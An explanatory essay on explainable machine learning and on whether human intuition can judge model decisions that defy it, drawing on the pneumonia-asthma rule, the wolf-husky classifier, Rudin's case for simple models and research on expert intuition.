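# Can Common Sense Judge Machine Decisions That Defy Intuition?

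## What does it mean for a machine decision to defy intuition?

In machine learning, a computer derives a decision rule from past examples, so no programmer has to write it. Lenders use such rules to score loan applicants, doctors use them to estimate patients' risks, and some judges see predictions of whether a defendant will reoffend. Part of the appeal is that a computer can find patterns nobody expected. But the people affected by a decision tend to judge it by whether its reasons make sense to them. Selbst and Barocas (2018) argued in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that this habit fails where machine learning has most to offer, because intuition catches obvious errors but is little help in judging patterns that are merely strange. Whether they are right depends partly on what "making sense" means, since a decision can fail to make sense in more than one way.

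### How a lender's model learns

A lender might have records of 100,000 old loans. Each record shows whether the borrower repaid, along with facts from the application, called features, such as the borrower's income, years in the current job and number of missed payments. A learning algorithm starts with a rough rule, then repeatedly compares the rule's predictions with what the borrowers did and adjusts the rule to reduce the errors. The final rule, called the model, turns a new applicant's features into a score.

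A rule can fit the old loans too well, which statisticians call overfitting. Given enough features, the algorithm may predict that left-handed dentists with red cars always repay, because all four in the records did. To guard against this, the lender sets aside, say, 20,000 of the loans before training and measures the model's accuracy only on those. A pattern that appeared by chance in the other 80,000 will usually not hold in the loans set aside.

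This test can miss some errors because the held-back loans come from the same records as the training loans. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, examined a model that sorted newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It was 94% accurate on held-back messages, but it relied partly on words like "Posting", which have nothing to do with either subject. That word occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The held-back messages had the same pattern, so testing on them didn't reveal the problem. A pattern that predicts well in the training data but fails where people use the model is called a shortcut. Shortcuts show up under distribution shift, when the cases the model meets differ from those it learned from. A good score on held-back loans is therefore evidence that a pattern is real in this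 lender's records, but much weaker evidence that it will hold for next year's applicants or another town's.

### Intuition, common sense and expertise

Intuition here means judging from stored knowledge and experience without explicitly reasoning through the evidence. Common sense is intuition based on knowledge that most people can be assumed to share. For example, people need no training to expect trouble from a borrower who has missed three payments. Domain expertise is the knowledge and intuition that come from training and practice in one field. A credit officer might notice a warning sign in the order in which someone opened their accounts, while an outsider would miss it.

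Either kind can lead a person to override the model, which means setting its recommendation aside. Overreliance is the opposite mistake, following an output that is wrong. Many overrides come from a feeling that the recommendation lacks what social scientists call "face validity." A measure has face validity if it seems credible because it fits what people already understand about the subject.

### Hard to follow, or hard to make sense of

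Selbst and Barocas separate two complaints that people often confuse. The first is that a model is inscrutable, meaning its rules are so numerous, complex and interdependent that a person cannot work out how it turns inputs into outputs. The test is whether someone could work through at least part of the model in their head, for example by predicting how an applicant's score would change if their income rose. Four mathematical properties affect how easy this is.

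- Linearity: each extra unit of a feature changes the score by the same amount.
- Monotonicity: as a feature rises, the score moves in one direction only, always up or always down.
- Continuity: small changes in a feature produce small changes in the score, with no sudden jumps.
- Number of features: people can picture two or three at once, and lose track of the interactions as the count grows.

A real credit scorecard from around 1980, which the legal scholar Winnie Taylor described and Selbst and Barocas retell, broke every one of these. Length of residence was only one of its features. Applicants who had lived at their address for less than six months got 39 points. Those who had lived there between six months and a year and five months got 30, and those between a year and a half and three years and five months got 27. Applicants did not get 39 points again until they had lived there for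 seven and a half years.

The other complaint is that a model is nonintuitive, meaning that a person may understand its rule perfectly well and still have no basis for expecting it or ruling it out. Imagine that the lender's model gives 20 points to applicants who buy more pears than any other fruit, takes off a point for every 500 photographs on their phone, and adds 15 if they last bought shoes on a Tuesday. The score is easy to compute, but nobody could explain why it should predict repayment or show by reasoning alone that it doesn't.

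The two properties vary separately, which gives four cases. (The neural network in the last of them is a model made of layers of simple calculations with a very large number of adjustable weights.)

| | The features have an obvious bearing on repayment | The features have no obvious bearing on repayment |
|---|---|---|
| **A person can follow the rule** | Fixed points for income, existing debts and missed payments | Fixed points for favourite fruit, stored photographs and the weekday of the last shoe purchase |
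| **No person can follow the rule (inscrutable)** | 500 features from income and repayment records, combined through thousands of interacting branches | 5,000 features from phone and shopping records, combined by a neural network |

The bottom-left case needs a qualification, because only its individual features look sensible. Selbst and Barocas hold that nothing about a model can be intuitive if it can't be examined at all. They seem right, since 500 sensible features can still combine into a rule that would startle any banker who could read it. A model therefore has to be made readable before anyone can judge whether it is intuitive, and it may still turn out to be bizarre.

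They also distinguish "nonintuitive" from "unintuitive" and "counterintuitive". An unintuitive result is one that people would not expect but easily understand once they hear the explanation. Suppose applicants who ask for exactly £10,000 default more often than those who ask for £9,640. Most people would understand why once they were told that the second group had probably priced what they meant to buy. A counterintuitive result is the opposite of what people expect, as when the old scorecard gave more points to someone who had just moved than to someone who had been settled for three years. People can apply intuition to both kinds of result, even if it is wrong, but they have no intuition to apply to a nonintuitive result like the one about the pears.

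Some critics blame this strangeness on machine learning's reliance on correlation alone, and would require models to rest on causes. Selbst and Barocas answer that causes can be just as strange. What a person does on a given day may depend on mood, sleep and lunch, in combinations no one would guess. If an experiment proved that pears cause repayment, the fruit scorecard would be much more trustworthy, but it would still seem almost as strange.

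### Four ways of explaining a decision

Explainable AI refers to methods meant to show people how a model works or why it gave a particular output. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) divides the field into methods that try to make the model itself transparent and "post-hoc" methods, which leave the model unchanged and explain its behaviour afterwards.

The most direct approach is to build a model simple enough to read. Developers can restrict it to a few features, use a decision tree (a set of nested yes-or-no questions that anyone can follow), or penalise complexity during training. Suppose the lender's whole model works like this: it starts with 300 points, adds 4 for every £1,000 of income, subtracts 30 for each missed payment, adds 5 for each year in the current job, and refuses anyone below 400. Dana earns £30,000, has missed three payments and has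 been in her job for eight years. She scores 300 + 120 − 90 + 40 = 370, so the lender refuses her. This kind of simplicity need not reduce accuracy, though practitioners commonly believe it does. Penalising complexity also removes weak patterns that are probably accidents of the training data. But Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, point out that a simple model that performs as well as a complex one can be very hard to find, and in some cases may not exist.

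When a model is too complex to read, feature attribution can score how much each feature contributed to one prediction. LIME, a method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, and records the outputs. It then fits a linear rule with a limited number of features to those results, counting the copies closest to the original case most heavily. The rule's weights are the explanation, and they apply only near that case. In an example from Babic and colleagues, the weights for a refused applicant, Steve, would not carry over to another applicant, Stacey, because a straight line can approximate a curve near one point but not along its whole length.

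*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents SHAP, which uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly among players. Babic and colleagues illustrate the method with a shared taxi. If Alice books first, the ride costs $10, and adding Bob costs another $10. If Bob books first, it costs $15, and adding Alice costs another $5. Averaging over the two orders, Alice owes $7.50 and Bob owes $12.50. SHAP treats features like the passengers. It starts from the average prediction, adds the applicant's features one at a time, records how much each changes the expected prediction, and averages those changes over every possible order. With 20 features there are more than two quintillion orders, so in practice the software estimates the averages.

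For a linear model with independent features the averaging collapses into a simple formula, which also appears in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026):

contribution = weight × (the applicant's value − the average value)

Suppose the lender's average applicant earns £40,000, has missed one payment and has been in the job for six years, which makes the average score 460. Dana's 370 then breaks down as follows.

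| Feature | Weight | Average | Dana | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (£ thousand) | 4 | 40 | 30 | −40 |
| Missed payments | −30 | 1 | 3 | −60 |
| Years in job | 5 | 6 | 8 | +10 |

The contributions sum to −90, the difference between 460 and 370. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a prediction by adding up contributions, only Shapley values meet three conditions: the contributions add up to the prediction, a missing feature contributes zero, and a feature's contribution never shrinks when the model changes in a way that increases that feature's effect.

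A single number per feature still loses information when features depend on one another. Mittelstadt and colleagues borrow an example about insects. Someone who takes a six-legged, four-winged creature for a bee will not change their mind on hearing that it has three wings, may switch to a fly on hearing two, and will accept a spider only if it has eight legs and no wings. No pair of weights can show how much of the belief depends on the legs and how much on the wings. Even exact numbers, like Dana's, describe only the model's arithmetic. The −60 is how much the missed payments counted against her. Whether they should count that much is a matter of justification, which concerns why a decision or the use of a model is right rather than how it came about.

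A lender could also explain a refusal by pointing to similar past cases. In the technique Mittelstadt and colleagues describe, software uses the trained model to measure similarity and finds the cases in the training data closest to Dana's, which the lender then shows her. She might see five earlier borrowers, four of whom defaulted. The comparison is concrete and needs no mathematics, but she has to guess what the five have in common with her, and if the model is a strange one, she may not see the resemblance.

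The last approach is to tell the applicant what would have changed the outcome. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, use the case of someone refused a loan on an income of £30,000 who would have received it on £45,000. Ideally the explanation names the smallest change that would reverse the decision, and finding it does not require anyone to understand how the model works internally. Dana would have reached 400 with one fewer missed payment, an income of £37,500, or six more years in her job. Which of these is "smallest" depends on how one weighs pounds against years. Wachter and colleagues suggest offering a varied set that takes into account what the person can change, such as Dana's income rather than a payment she has already missed. The explanation describes only what the score depends on, and the score could be wrong,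 so it does not imply that a raise would make her a safer borrower.

### Plausible and faithful

An explanation can satisfy everyone who reads it and still be wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. In practice, a plausible explanation is one that fits what its reader already believes. Dana's three-line scorecard is its own faithful explanation. LIME and SHAP explanations of a complex model are faithful only to a degree, because any simplification leaves something out.

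Readers cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation reflects how a model works. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that if readers knew the model well enough to check the explanation, they would not have needed one. Showing that people make better decisions with the explanation does not settle the question either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked.

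Researchers therefore test faithfulness on the model itself, for instance by deleting the features an explanation ranks highest and checking whether the prediction changes. No single test is generally accepted. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on systems that can fluently explain their own answers, still describes faithfulness as an open problem, with results that vary by task and model.

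If the scorecard of pears, photographs and shoes refused an applicant, a faithful explanation would list those three things, but it would be so implausible that almost any applicant would take it for a fault in the software. An explanation that cited low income would be plausible, even though it would be false.

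## Why might common sense be a poor judge of such decisions?

A faithful explanation of the pear scorecard would show an applicant exactly how the lender reached its decision, and she still wouldn't know whether the decision was a good one. The argument that Selbst and Barocas make starts from that gap. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People want explanations of a model mainly so that they can judge whether its decisions are sound.
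2. An explanation only describes what the model does, and people rely on intuition to get from the description to a verdict.
3. Intuition settles the cases that are obviously good or obviously bad.
4. The value of machine learning lies largely in patterns that fall outside those cases.
5. So explaining a model does not, by itself, justify it.

People also want explanations for reasons that have little to do with judging the model. Someone refused a loan may feel that the lender owes her an explanation out of respect, or may want to know what to change before she applies again. Selbst and Barocas accept both reasons but set them aside, because an explanation can serve either purpose without showing whether the rule is any good. Telling Dana that she would have got the loan with an income of £37,500 takes the scorecard as given. They complain that it also shifts responsibility for a bad outcome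 from the people who designed the system to the people it affects.

Selbst and Barocas base their claim that judging is the main purpose of explanation on their reading of the legal and technical literature. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, makes the same claim about most research on explainable AI, but he cites them for it, so he adds little independent support. The argument depends only on the weaker claim that many people ask for explanations in order to judge, which is hard to doubt.

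The role of intuition is easy to miss because using it feels like part of reading the explanation. Dana's scorecard takes off 30 points for each missed payment. A reader who thinks "fair enough" has added her own knowledge that people who miss payments tend to miss more of them. Selbst and Barocas call intuition the "unacknowledged bridge" between describing a decision and evaluating it. They find that people rely on it in the same way to judge whether a pattern is real and whether it is fair to use. People can evaluate decisions in other ways, such as testing the model on fresh data or, as Selbst and Barocas recommend, documenting why its developers built it as they did, but they usually rely on intuition, as the premise states.

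### What intuition is good for

Selbst and Barocas concede that intuition has considerable value. A model learns only from its training data, while people can draw on everything else they have learned and immediately reject a pattern that contradicts it. Domain expertise makes them better at this. Social scientists routinely distrust measures that lack face validity, and Selbst and Barocas consider this a proper part of social science. People can also use intuition to come up with rival explanations for a surprising result, and then debate them.

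An experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues supports the concession. They cleaned the newsgroup model that relied on words like "Posting" by removing many of the words that wouldn't carry over to other texts. On held-back newsgroup messages, the original model was more accurate, scoring 94.0% against 88.6%. On web pages about atheism and Christianity that were new to both models, the cleaned version scored 69.0% against 57.3%. They then recruited people online who knew the basics about religion but were not experts in machine learning, and showed them explanations of both models' predictions. These participants were good at picking the model that did better on the web pages, whereas anyone going by accuracy on the newsgroup messages would have picked the original.

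In a follow-up, similar recruits crossed out words they thought irrelevant, and the researchers retrained the model without those words. Three rounds took each chain of participants about 11 minutes in total and produced a model that did much better on the web pages. Common sense worked here because most people know which words are relevant to religion.

### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American research project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks, which nobody could interpret. Another method produced if-then rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

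The correlation was real. Doctors usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their risk of dying fell below that of the general population. Acting on the correlation could still kill people, as some invented figures show. Suppose that 20% of asthmatics with pneumonia would die if sent home, 5% die in intensive care, and 11% of other patients die under their usual care. For asthmatics, the records contain only the 5% rate, because the hospital never sent them home. A model that predicts 5% is right as long as doctors keep treating asthmatics the same way, so an official could safely use it to forecast next year's deaths. But if a hospital sent asthmatics home because the model rated them low risk, it would remove the care that produced the 5% rate, and 20% of them would die.

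Testing on held-back patients would not have exposed the danger, because those patients had received the same care. In slides for a later talk, Caruana (2017) imagined a model trained on a million patients with superb test results, and argued that a hospital could not safely use it until a human expert could understand and edit it.

The researchers could have repaired the neural networks by retraining them without the asthmatic patients or deleting the asthma feature. They gave up on the networks because they couldn't tell what else might need repairing. If pregnant women with pneumonia also got especially aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy was protective and recommended sending them home. They used logistic regression instead, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but the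 researchers could find its weight and change it.

This choice reduced accuracy. A common measure of accuracy, the AUC, is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5. On one dataset the neural networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, but on another the gap was only about 0.02.

Two decades later Caruana and colleagues went back to the dataset with the small gap, which covers 14,199 patients and 46 features. They used a model that adds together a separate risk curve for each feature and a few extra terms for pairs of features. A doctor can inspect any curve and redraw it. The model scored 0.857, the best of the five kinds they compared. It showed the asthma pattern again, along with two patterns that the original project had not recognised. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest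 pain both seemed to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care, and wanted someone to check before changing the curves.

Common sense deserves some of the credit, because the rule looked wrong to anyone who knew what asthma was, and that prompted the right question. But concluding that the pattern was false would have been a mistake, and seeing why the rule was dangerous required knowing how hospitals treated asthmatics. Selbst and Barocas's retelling adds another plausible cause, that asthmatics monitor their breathing and so get to hospital sooner, but this isn't in the paper they cite for it.

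They mainly argue that the case was unusually easy. Asthma and pneumonia both affect breathing, so doctors had a firm expectation that the rule violated. People notice counterintuitive results like this one, but they may not be able to judge nonintuitive results, for which they have no expectation to compare against.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

Selbst and Barocas's other case is a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies in photographs based on snow. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built it to be bad, although Selbst and Barocas describe it as a deep-learning model whose flaw researchers discovered with LIME. Ribeiro's team chose 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then trained a simple logistic regression on image features from one of Google's neural networks. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever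 there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise.

The researchers tested whether people would notice that the model was using snow to tell wolves from huskies. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right. The two mistakes were a husky in snow, which the model labelled a wolf, and a wolf without snow, which it labelled a husky. The students said whether they trusted the model to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered again after seeing the same pictures with LIME's explanations, which marked the parts of each image that had mattered most.

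| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the group was small. No comparison group looked at the pictures a second time without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from looking again. The larger limitation is that the students judged only one model, a bad one. A student who distrusted every model with an odd explanation would have got a perfect score. The test shows that explanations help people catch an error they can recognise, but not whether the same people would have accepted a sound model that relied on something odd.

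Selbst and Barocas explain why the example is so persuasive. Anyone can recognise snow in a picture and knows that it isn't part of a wolf, and it is easy to imagine how the mistake came about, since wolves tend to live in snowy places. They admit that while writing the passage they both remembered the finding, but disagreed about which animal had been standing in the snow until they looked it up. The story would have been just as convincing the other way round, since huskies pull sledges over snow.

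### If the feature had been skin cancer

Selbst and Barocas imagine a harder version of the pneumonia study, in which the model relied on a diagnosis of skin cancer instead of asthma. Skin cancer has no obvious connection to the lungs. They think it would be wrong to dismiss the pattern as an accident of the data, but that even an expert could not fit it into an intuitive story.

In the pneumonia model that Caruana and colleagues built, having cancer of any kind raised the predicted risk. They easily explained this by noting that some cancer drugs suppress the immune system and that patients in the final stages are often bedridden. Someone could say much the same about skin cancer. If the model had found that skin cancer lowered the risk, someone could say that these patients see doctors regularly and so get antibiotics early. Since an expert could explain either result, having an explanation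 is no evidence that the result is true.

Selbst and Barocas come close to this point elsewhere, when they remark that people can't resist speculating about hidden causes. They cite a finding that employees who had installed a web browser other than the one that came with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. The chief analytics officer of the company involved suggested that installing a browser was the mark of an informed consumer who makes active choices. He may be right, but if those employees had left sooner, he could have explained that too, by saying that people who reject the default browser are also less willing to stay in a mediocre job.

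The real pneumonia model also contained patterns similar to the hypothetical one. Its risk curve for age jumped slightly at 67 and again at about 86. Caruana and colleagues suggested that the jump at 67 arose because many patients in the 1990s retired at around 65, which could have changed their insurance and activity levels. They found the jump at 86 "harder to explain". Doctors might treat patients over 85 differently, or the jump might not be real. Past age 100, the risk seemed to fall. They attributed this to having very few patients that old, but also mentioned that people who live so long may have unusually favourable genes.

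The researchers proposed training the model on another sample to see whether the jump at 86 persisted. They did not try to settle these questions by choosing the explanation that sounded best. They thought a readable model lets people raise questions that only further investigation can answer.

Anyone who finds a strange pattern and doesn't investigate it needs a default rule for whether to keep it. Selbst and Barocas observe that the technical researchers they discuss would keep such a pattern unless it was obviously wrong, while some legal scholars would exclude it unless it was obviously right. Intuition can't help us choose between these defaults, because they are meant for patterns that don't seem obviously right or obviously wrong.

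### Would causal models help?

The asthma case may seem to show that models should be based on causes. The hospitals needed to know what would happen to a patient if they sent her home. A causal model would have addressed that question, and a good one would have put asthmatics at high risk. Selbst and Barocas say that the only advantage of causal models would be more reliable predictions. This understates the advantage a little, because a causal model's predictions can remain right after a hospital changes whom it treats. The asthma rule was dangerous because it lacked this property.

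A reliable model can still be unintuitive. Proof that pears cause repayment would leave the fruit scorecard almost as strange as before. A doctor with proof that skin cancer protects people from pneumonia would be relying on the research, not on her own sense of how illness works. Selbst and Barocas think that people who object to "mere correlation" are often really objecting to correlations that clash with familiar causal stories. Those stories can be false, so a model based on the true causes might clash with them just as badly.

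Requiring a causal explanation can also let intuition back in before the research begins. Almost any event could in principle cause a later one, so researchers have to narrow the list of candidates before studying them. If they keep only the causes that seem plausible, they may never test a strange but real one. In medicine, as Caruana and colleagues point out, it is usually unethical to vary patients' care at random just to collect cleaner data, and researchers cannot assign skin cancer to half of a group. Human behaviour may not even have a complete causal explanation, because chance may partly determine who repays a loan or keeps a job.

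### How much of the value lies in strange patterns?

The argument depends heavily on the premise that machine learning is valuable largely because it finds patterns people would not intuit. If simple models built from sensible features did just as well, lenders and hospitals could use those and would seldom have to judge decisions that defy intuition. Selbst and Barocas assert the premise without measuring it, and there is evidence against it.

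In the best-known challenge, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that when data come as a well-prepared table of meaningful features, complex models such as neural networks often have no significant advantage over much simpler ones. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but Rudin reports that three if-then rules using only age and the number of past crimes predict equally well.

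Her own work on failures in New York City's electrical grid supports the same conclusion. The data were a messy mix of free-text repair tickets, inspection reports and cable records going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms she tried differed in performance by at most 1%. The larger gains came from using the results to find mistakes in the data and false assumptions about how the data had arisen, then processing the data again. In this case, people's ability to make sense of a model improved the predictions.

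Caruana and colleagues' results mostly support her view. Besides studying pneumonia, they predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 features. Their readable method had an AUC of 0.783, and the best complex model, a collection of decision trees, had 0.784. The readable model was readable only in a limited sense. Nobody would read all of its more than 4,000 terms, but a doctor could look at the few that mattered most for one patient.

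Rudin limits her claim to tables of meaningful features. She accepts that neural networks brought major gains in recognising images, where individual pixels mean nothing on their own, though she thinks some interpretability is possible there too. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a model with five to ten features is unsuitable for text. Even for tables, Rudin's claim is only that the pattern often holds. In the original pneumonia project, for example, neural networks beat logistic regression by 0.86 to 0.77 on one dataset.

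Newer work on tables is mixed on whether interpretability reduces accuracy. *XNNTab* (2025) describes an interpretable neural network that beat standard interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested and tied with logistic regression on the remaining one, so simple models do sometimes lose accuracy. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) reports a much smaller loss from a different kind of interpretability. It modifies a large pretrained model for tables so that each prediction comes from known cases with visible weights. Across 55 datasets, the modified versions averaged between 82.8% and 82.9% accuracy, against 83.1% for the original and 83.3% when several runs of the original were combined. A user can see which past cases counted, but the similarity between cases depends on 512 learned numbers with no everyday meaning, which makes the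 model much harder to understand than three rules about age and past crimes.

The choice of simple method also matters. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compares 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. When the task was to predict a quantity, two methods tended to perform best, one of them closely related to Caruana's additive curves. Methods that enforced very sparse models took significantly longer to train. The characteristics of a dataset indicated fairly well which methods would do well on it. A disappointing result from one simple model is therefore weak evidence that the problem needs a complex one.

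Some organisations accept less accuracy to get a model that makes sense to them. According to a 2016 article in Nautilus, a researcher named Malioutov offered an insurance company an accurate but inscrutable neural network and a less accurate model made of simple rules. Malioutov said the company valued intuition highly, and it chose the rules even though every percentage point of accuracy mattered to its business.

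Rudin's evidence is strongest against the idea that high-stakes decisions need inscrutable models. It bears less directly on strange patterns, because the comparisons usually begin with features that experts chose for their obvious relevance. Selbst and Barocas make this point about research on predicting reoffending that Rudin co-wrote. They argue that the same methods, given features with no intuitive link to the outcome, could produce a model that is simple to read but still too strange to make sense of. When three rules about age and past crimes match 130 factors, we learn that the extra complexity added little, but not what shoe purchases would have added. To find that out, a researcher would have to add odd features to sensible ones and measure how much the predictions improved on new cases.

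For a lender with good records of income and repayment, then, the premise about value looks doubtful, and the lender may lose very little by using a model that its staff can understand. The premise is more convincing for images. Choosing sensible features doesn't remove every strange pattern, since even a feature as sensible as a history of asthma can produce one in a pneumonia model.

### A wrong verdict or no verdict

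Selbst and Barocas make two different complaints about intuition. Their definition of "nonintuitive" implies that intuition leaves people with no judgment either way. Elsewhere they warn that intuition can mislead people into rejecting valid models because they are unfamiliar and accepting false discoveries because they fit existing beliefs.

It matters whether intuition gives no verdict or a wrong one. Someone who knows she has no idea whether pears predict repayment can look for data, but someone who feels sure that they don't has no reason to look. If intuition gives wrong verdicts, we also have less reason to trust it to settle the obvious cases. A false pattern that matches what everyone believes will look obviously good, so nobody will check it.

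To test either complaint, researchers would need a set of strange patterns that they had independently confirmed or ruled out, through new data or an experiment, and people who judged them without knowing the answers. Counting correct judgements would not be enough. Suppose 30 of 100 strange patterns are real and three imaginary people judge them all.

| | Real patterns accepted (of 30) | False patterns accepted (of 70) | Correct judgements (of 100) |
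|---|---|---|---|
| **Intuition helps** | 24 (80%) | 14 (20%) | 80 |
| **Intuition gives no verdict** | 3 (10%) | 7 (10%) | 66 |
| **Intuition gives the wrong verdict** | 3 (10%) | 21 (30%) | 52 |

The person in the middle row has no insight, yet gets two-thirds of the answers right by doubting nearly everything. Even the person in the bottom row, whose intuition is actively misleading, is right slightly more than half the time. A better test of insight is to compare how often each person accepts real patterns with how often they accept false ones. If intuition gives no guidance, those rates should be about equal, and people's confidence should have little to do with whether they are right. If intuition misleads people, their mistakes should lean towards what they already believed.

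To support the claim that intuition misleads, Selbst and Barocas cite psychological research on confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits one's existing beliefs, and on the narrative fallacy, the tendency to trust a story because it is coherent. The asthma and snow cases can't support this claim, because each involves one pattern that people were right to suspect, with no strange but sound patterns for comparison.

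## How reliable is human intuition about surprising claims?

Psychologists and sociologists have studied for decades how often intuition is wrong about surprising claims, mostly in cases that don't involve machines. They ask people to judge claims that researchers can check, or they follow professionals whose hunches soon prove right or wrong.

### When intuition becomes a skill

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career running experiments in which intuitive judgements went wrong, while Gary Klein studied professionals, such as fire commanders, whose intuitions were often excellent. They expected to disagree when they compared their findings, but their joint paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), gives a shared account of when to trust an expert's intuition. They adopt Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back a memory that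 supplies the answer. On this view, a commander who senses that a building is about to collapse is doing much the same thing as a child who recognises a dog.

Recognition is reliable only under two conditions. The environment must be regular, so that cues predict what happens next, and the person must have had enough practice to learn those cues, with quick, clear feedback on whether their judgments were right.

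A fire commander's intuition is usually reliable because buildings tend to give signs before they collapse, and he soon finds out whether he read them correctly. Klein and his colleagues expected commanders to choose between two possible plans, but most thought of only one. They imagined carrying it out and changed it if they saw a problem. This worked because they had more than ten years of experience with fires. The same commander could not rely on his intuition in a skyscraper whose structural supports had unexpectedly lost their heat shielding, because he would never have practised on such a fire.

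Stock picking fails the regularity condition. If public information reliably showed that a share was about to rise, buyers would already have pushed up the price. Practice doesn't help when there is nothing stable to learn. Some stock pickers will still do well by luck and mistake it for skill.

The loan officer is a less clear-cut case. Missed payments predict default, but Kahneman and Klein still count lending among the tasks with weak cues, because so few borrowers default. The feedback is poor too. Suppose an officer approves 500 loans a year and 5% of them go bad. She sees 25 defaults, many of them long after the decision, and never learns whether the people she refused would have repaid. If 100 of her borrowers share a feature associated with a 7% default rate, she should expect seven defaults from that group instead of five, a difference too small to notice from experience. Kahneman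 and Klein would leave this task to algorithms, which can detect weak cues and apply them consistently.

Feedback can also mislead people. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often had a hunch that a patient on his ward was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands, so he spread the disease and his hunches came true. The pneumonia records had a similar flaw, since the doctors' own treatment had produced the low death rate among asthmatics.

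### Why a new pattern leaves experts without practice

A newly discovered pattern fails the practice condition almost by definition. The link between pears and repayment might be perfectly regular, but no credit officer has spent years predicting repayment from pears and learning whether she was right, and her experience with missed payments doesn't transfer. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for professionals' skill at some parts of their work but not others. Neither the professionals nor observers can easily tell where that skill stops. An auditor, for example, may be very good with accounts receivable but much worse at noticing signs of fraud.

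Intuition is more reliable when the person judging a pattern has seen it before. In one of the studies Kahneman and Klein describe, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests showed it. At first the nurses couldn't explain how, but researchers who questioned them closely about particular cases identified a range of cues, some not yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A doctor who knew only adult patients would have found those cues counterintuitive and might well have rejected them. The nurses could rely on them because they had seen many sick babies and learned what happened to each one.

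Lack of practice does more harm because people can't feel it. Kahneman and Klein find that an answer comes to mind with or without skill, and nothing in the experience shows which kind it is. Confidence often depends more on whether the information is consistent than on how good it is, so weak evidence that keeps repeating the same point can be very convincing.

People also tend to replace a hard question with an easier one. When asked to guess the university grades of Julie, a student who could read fluently at four, most people choose grades as impressive as her early reading, although the two are only weakly related. Similarly, when people are asked whether a strange pattern is real, they may instead answer whether they can think of a reason for it.

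Kahneman and Klein are more positive about experts' ability to notice that something is odd. Some physicians can sense that a case doesn't fit any familiar category and that they need to search deliberately for the diagnosis. Here the expert detects a break in a pattern she knows well. Judging whether her own hunch about the cause is sound is a different task, and people, including experts, are not good at it.

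### Almost any result can seem obvious

The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld gave the classic demonstration of this weakness in 1949, in a review of *The American Soldier*, a huge survey of American servicemen in the Second World War. He listed several supposed findings, along with the explanations readers would probably supply, and then revealed that each was the opposite of what the researchers had found. One was that better-educated men had shown more psychological symptoms than less-educated men, supposedly because intellectuals are less stable than the man in the street. Another was that southerners had coped better than northerners with the heat of the Pacific islands, supposedly because they were used to hot weather. Lazarsfeld added that readers would also have called the real results obvious if he had begun with them.

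The sociologist Duncan Watts builds on this example in his 2011 book *Everything Is Obvious*. He argues that common sense seems to explain the world well because people can use it to find a reason for whatever happened. But Lazarsfeld picked his findings to make a point, so his list doesn't measure how often people are fooled.

Baruch Fischhoff measured the effect in experiments published in 1975. Participants read about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Those who weren't told how it ended gave a British victory about a 34% chance on average. Others read the same account with an added sentence saying the British had won, and they put the chance at about 57%. Fischhoff told other groups that the war had ended differently, and they gave higher estimates for whichever outcome they had heard. When he asked people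 to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, they still gave it too high a probability. This hindsight bias makes it hard for people who have already seen a finding to judge whether they would have expected it, so researchers who want to know what people expect have to ask them before revealing the finding.

Explaining a false result can also make people believe it. In 1980 Craig Anderson, Mark Lepper and Lee Ross gave people case histories of two firefighters, one successful and one unsuccessful. Half the participants read that the successful one liked taking risks, and the other half read that he was cautious. Some also explained in writing why risk-taking should go with success or failure. The researchers then told them that both cases were made up. Many participants still believed in the connection they had been shown, and the results suggested that this was partly because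 they had worked out a reason for it. People easily found reasons for either connection, just as a doctor could explain why skin cancer raised the risk of pneumonia or lowered it.

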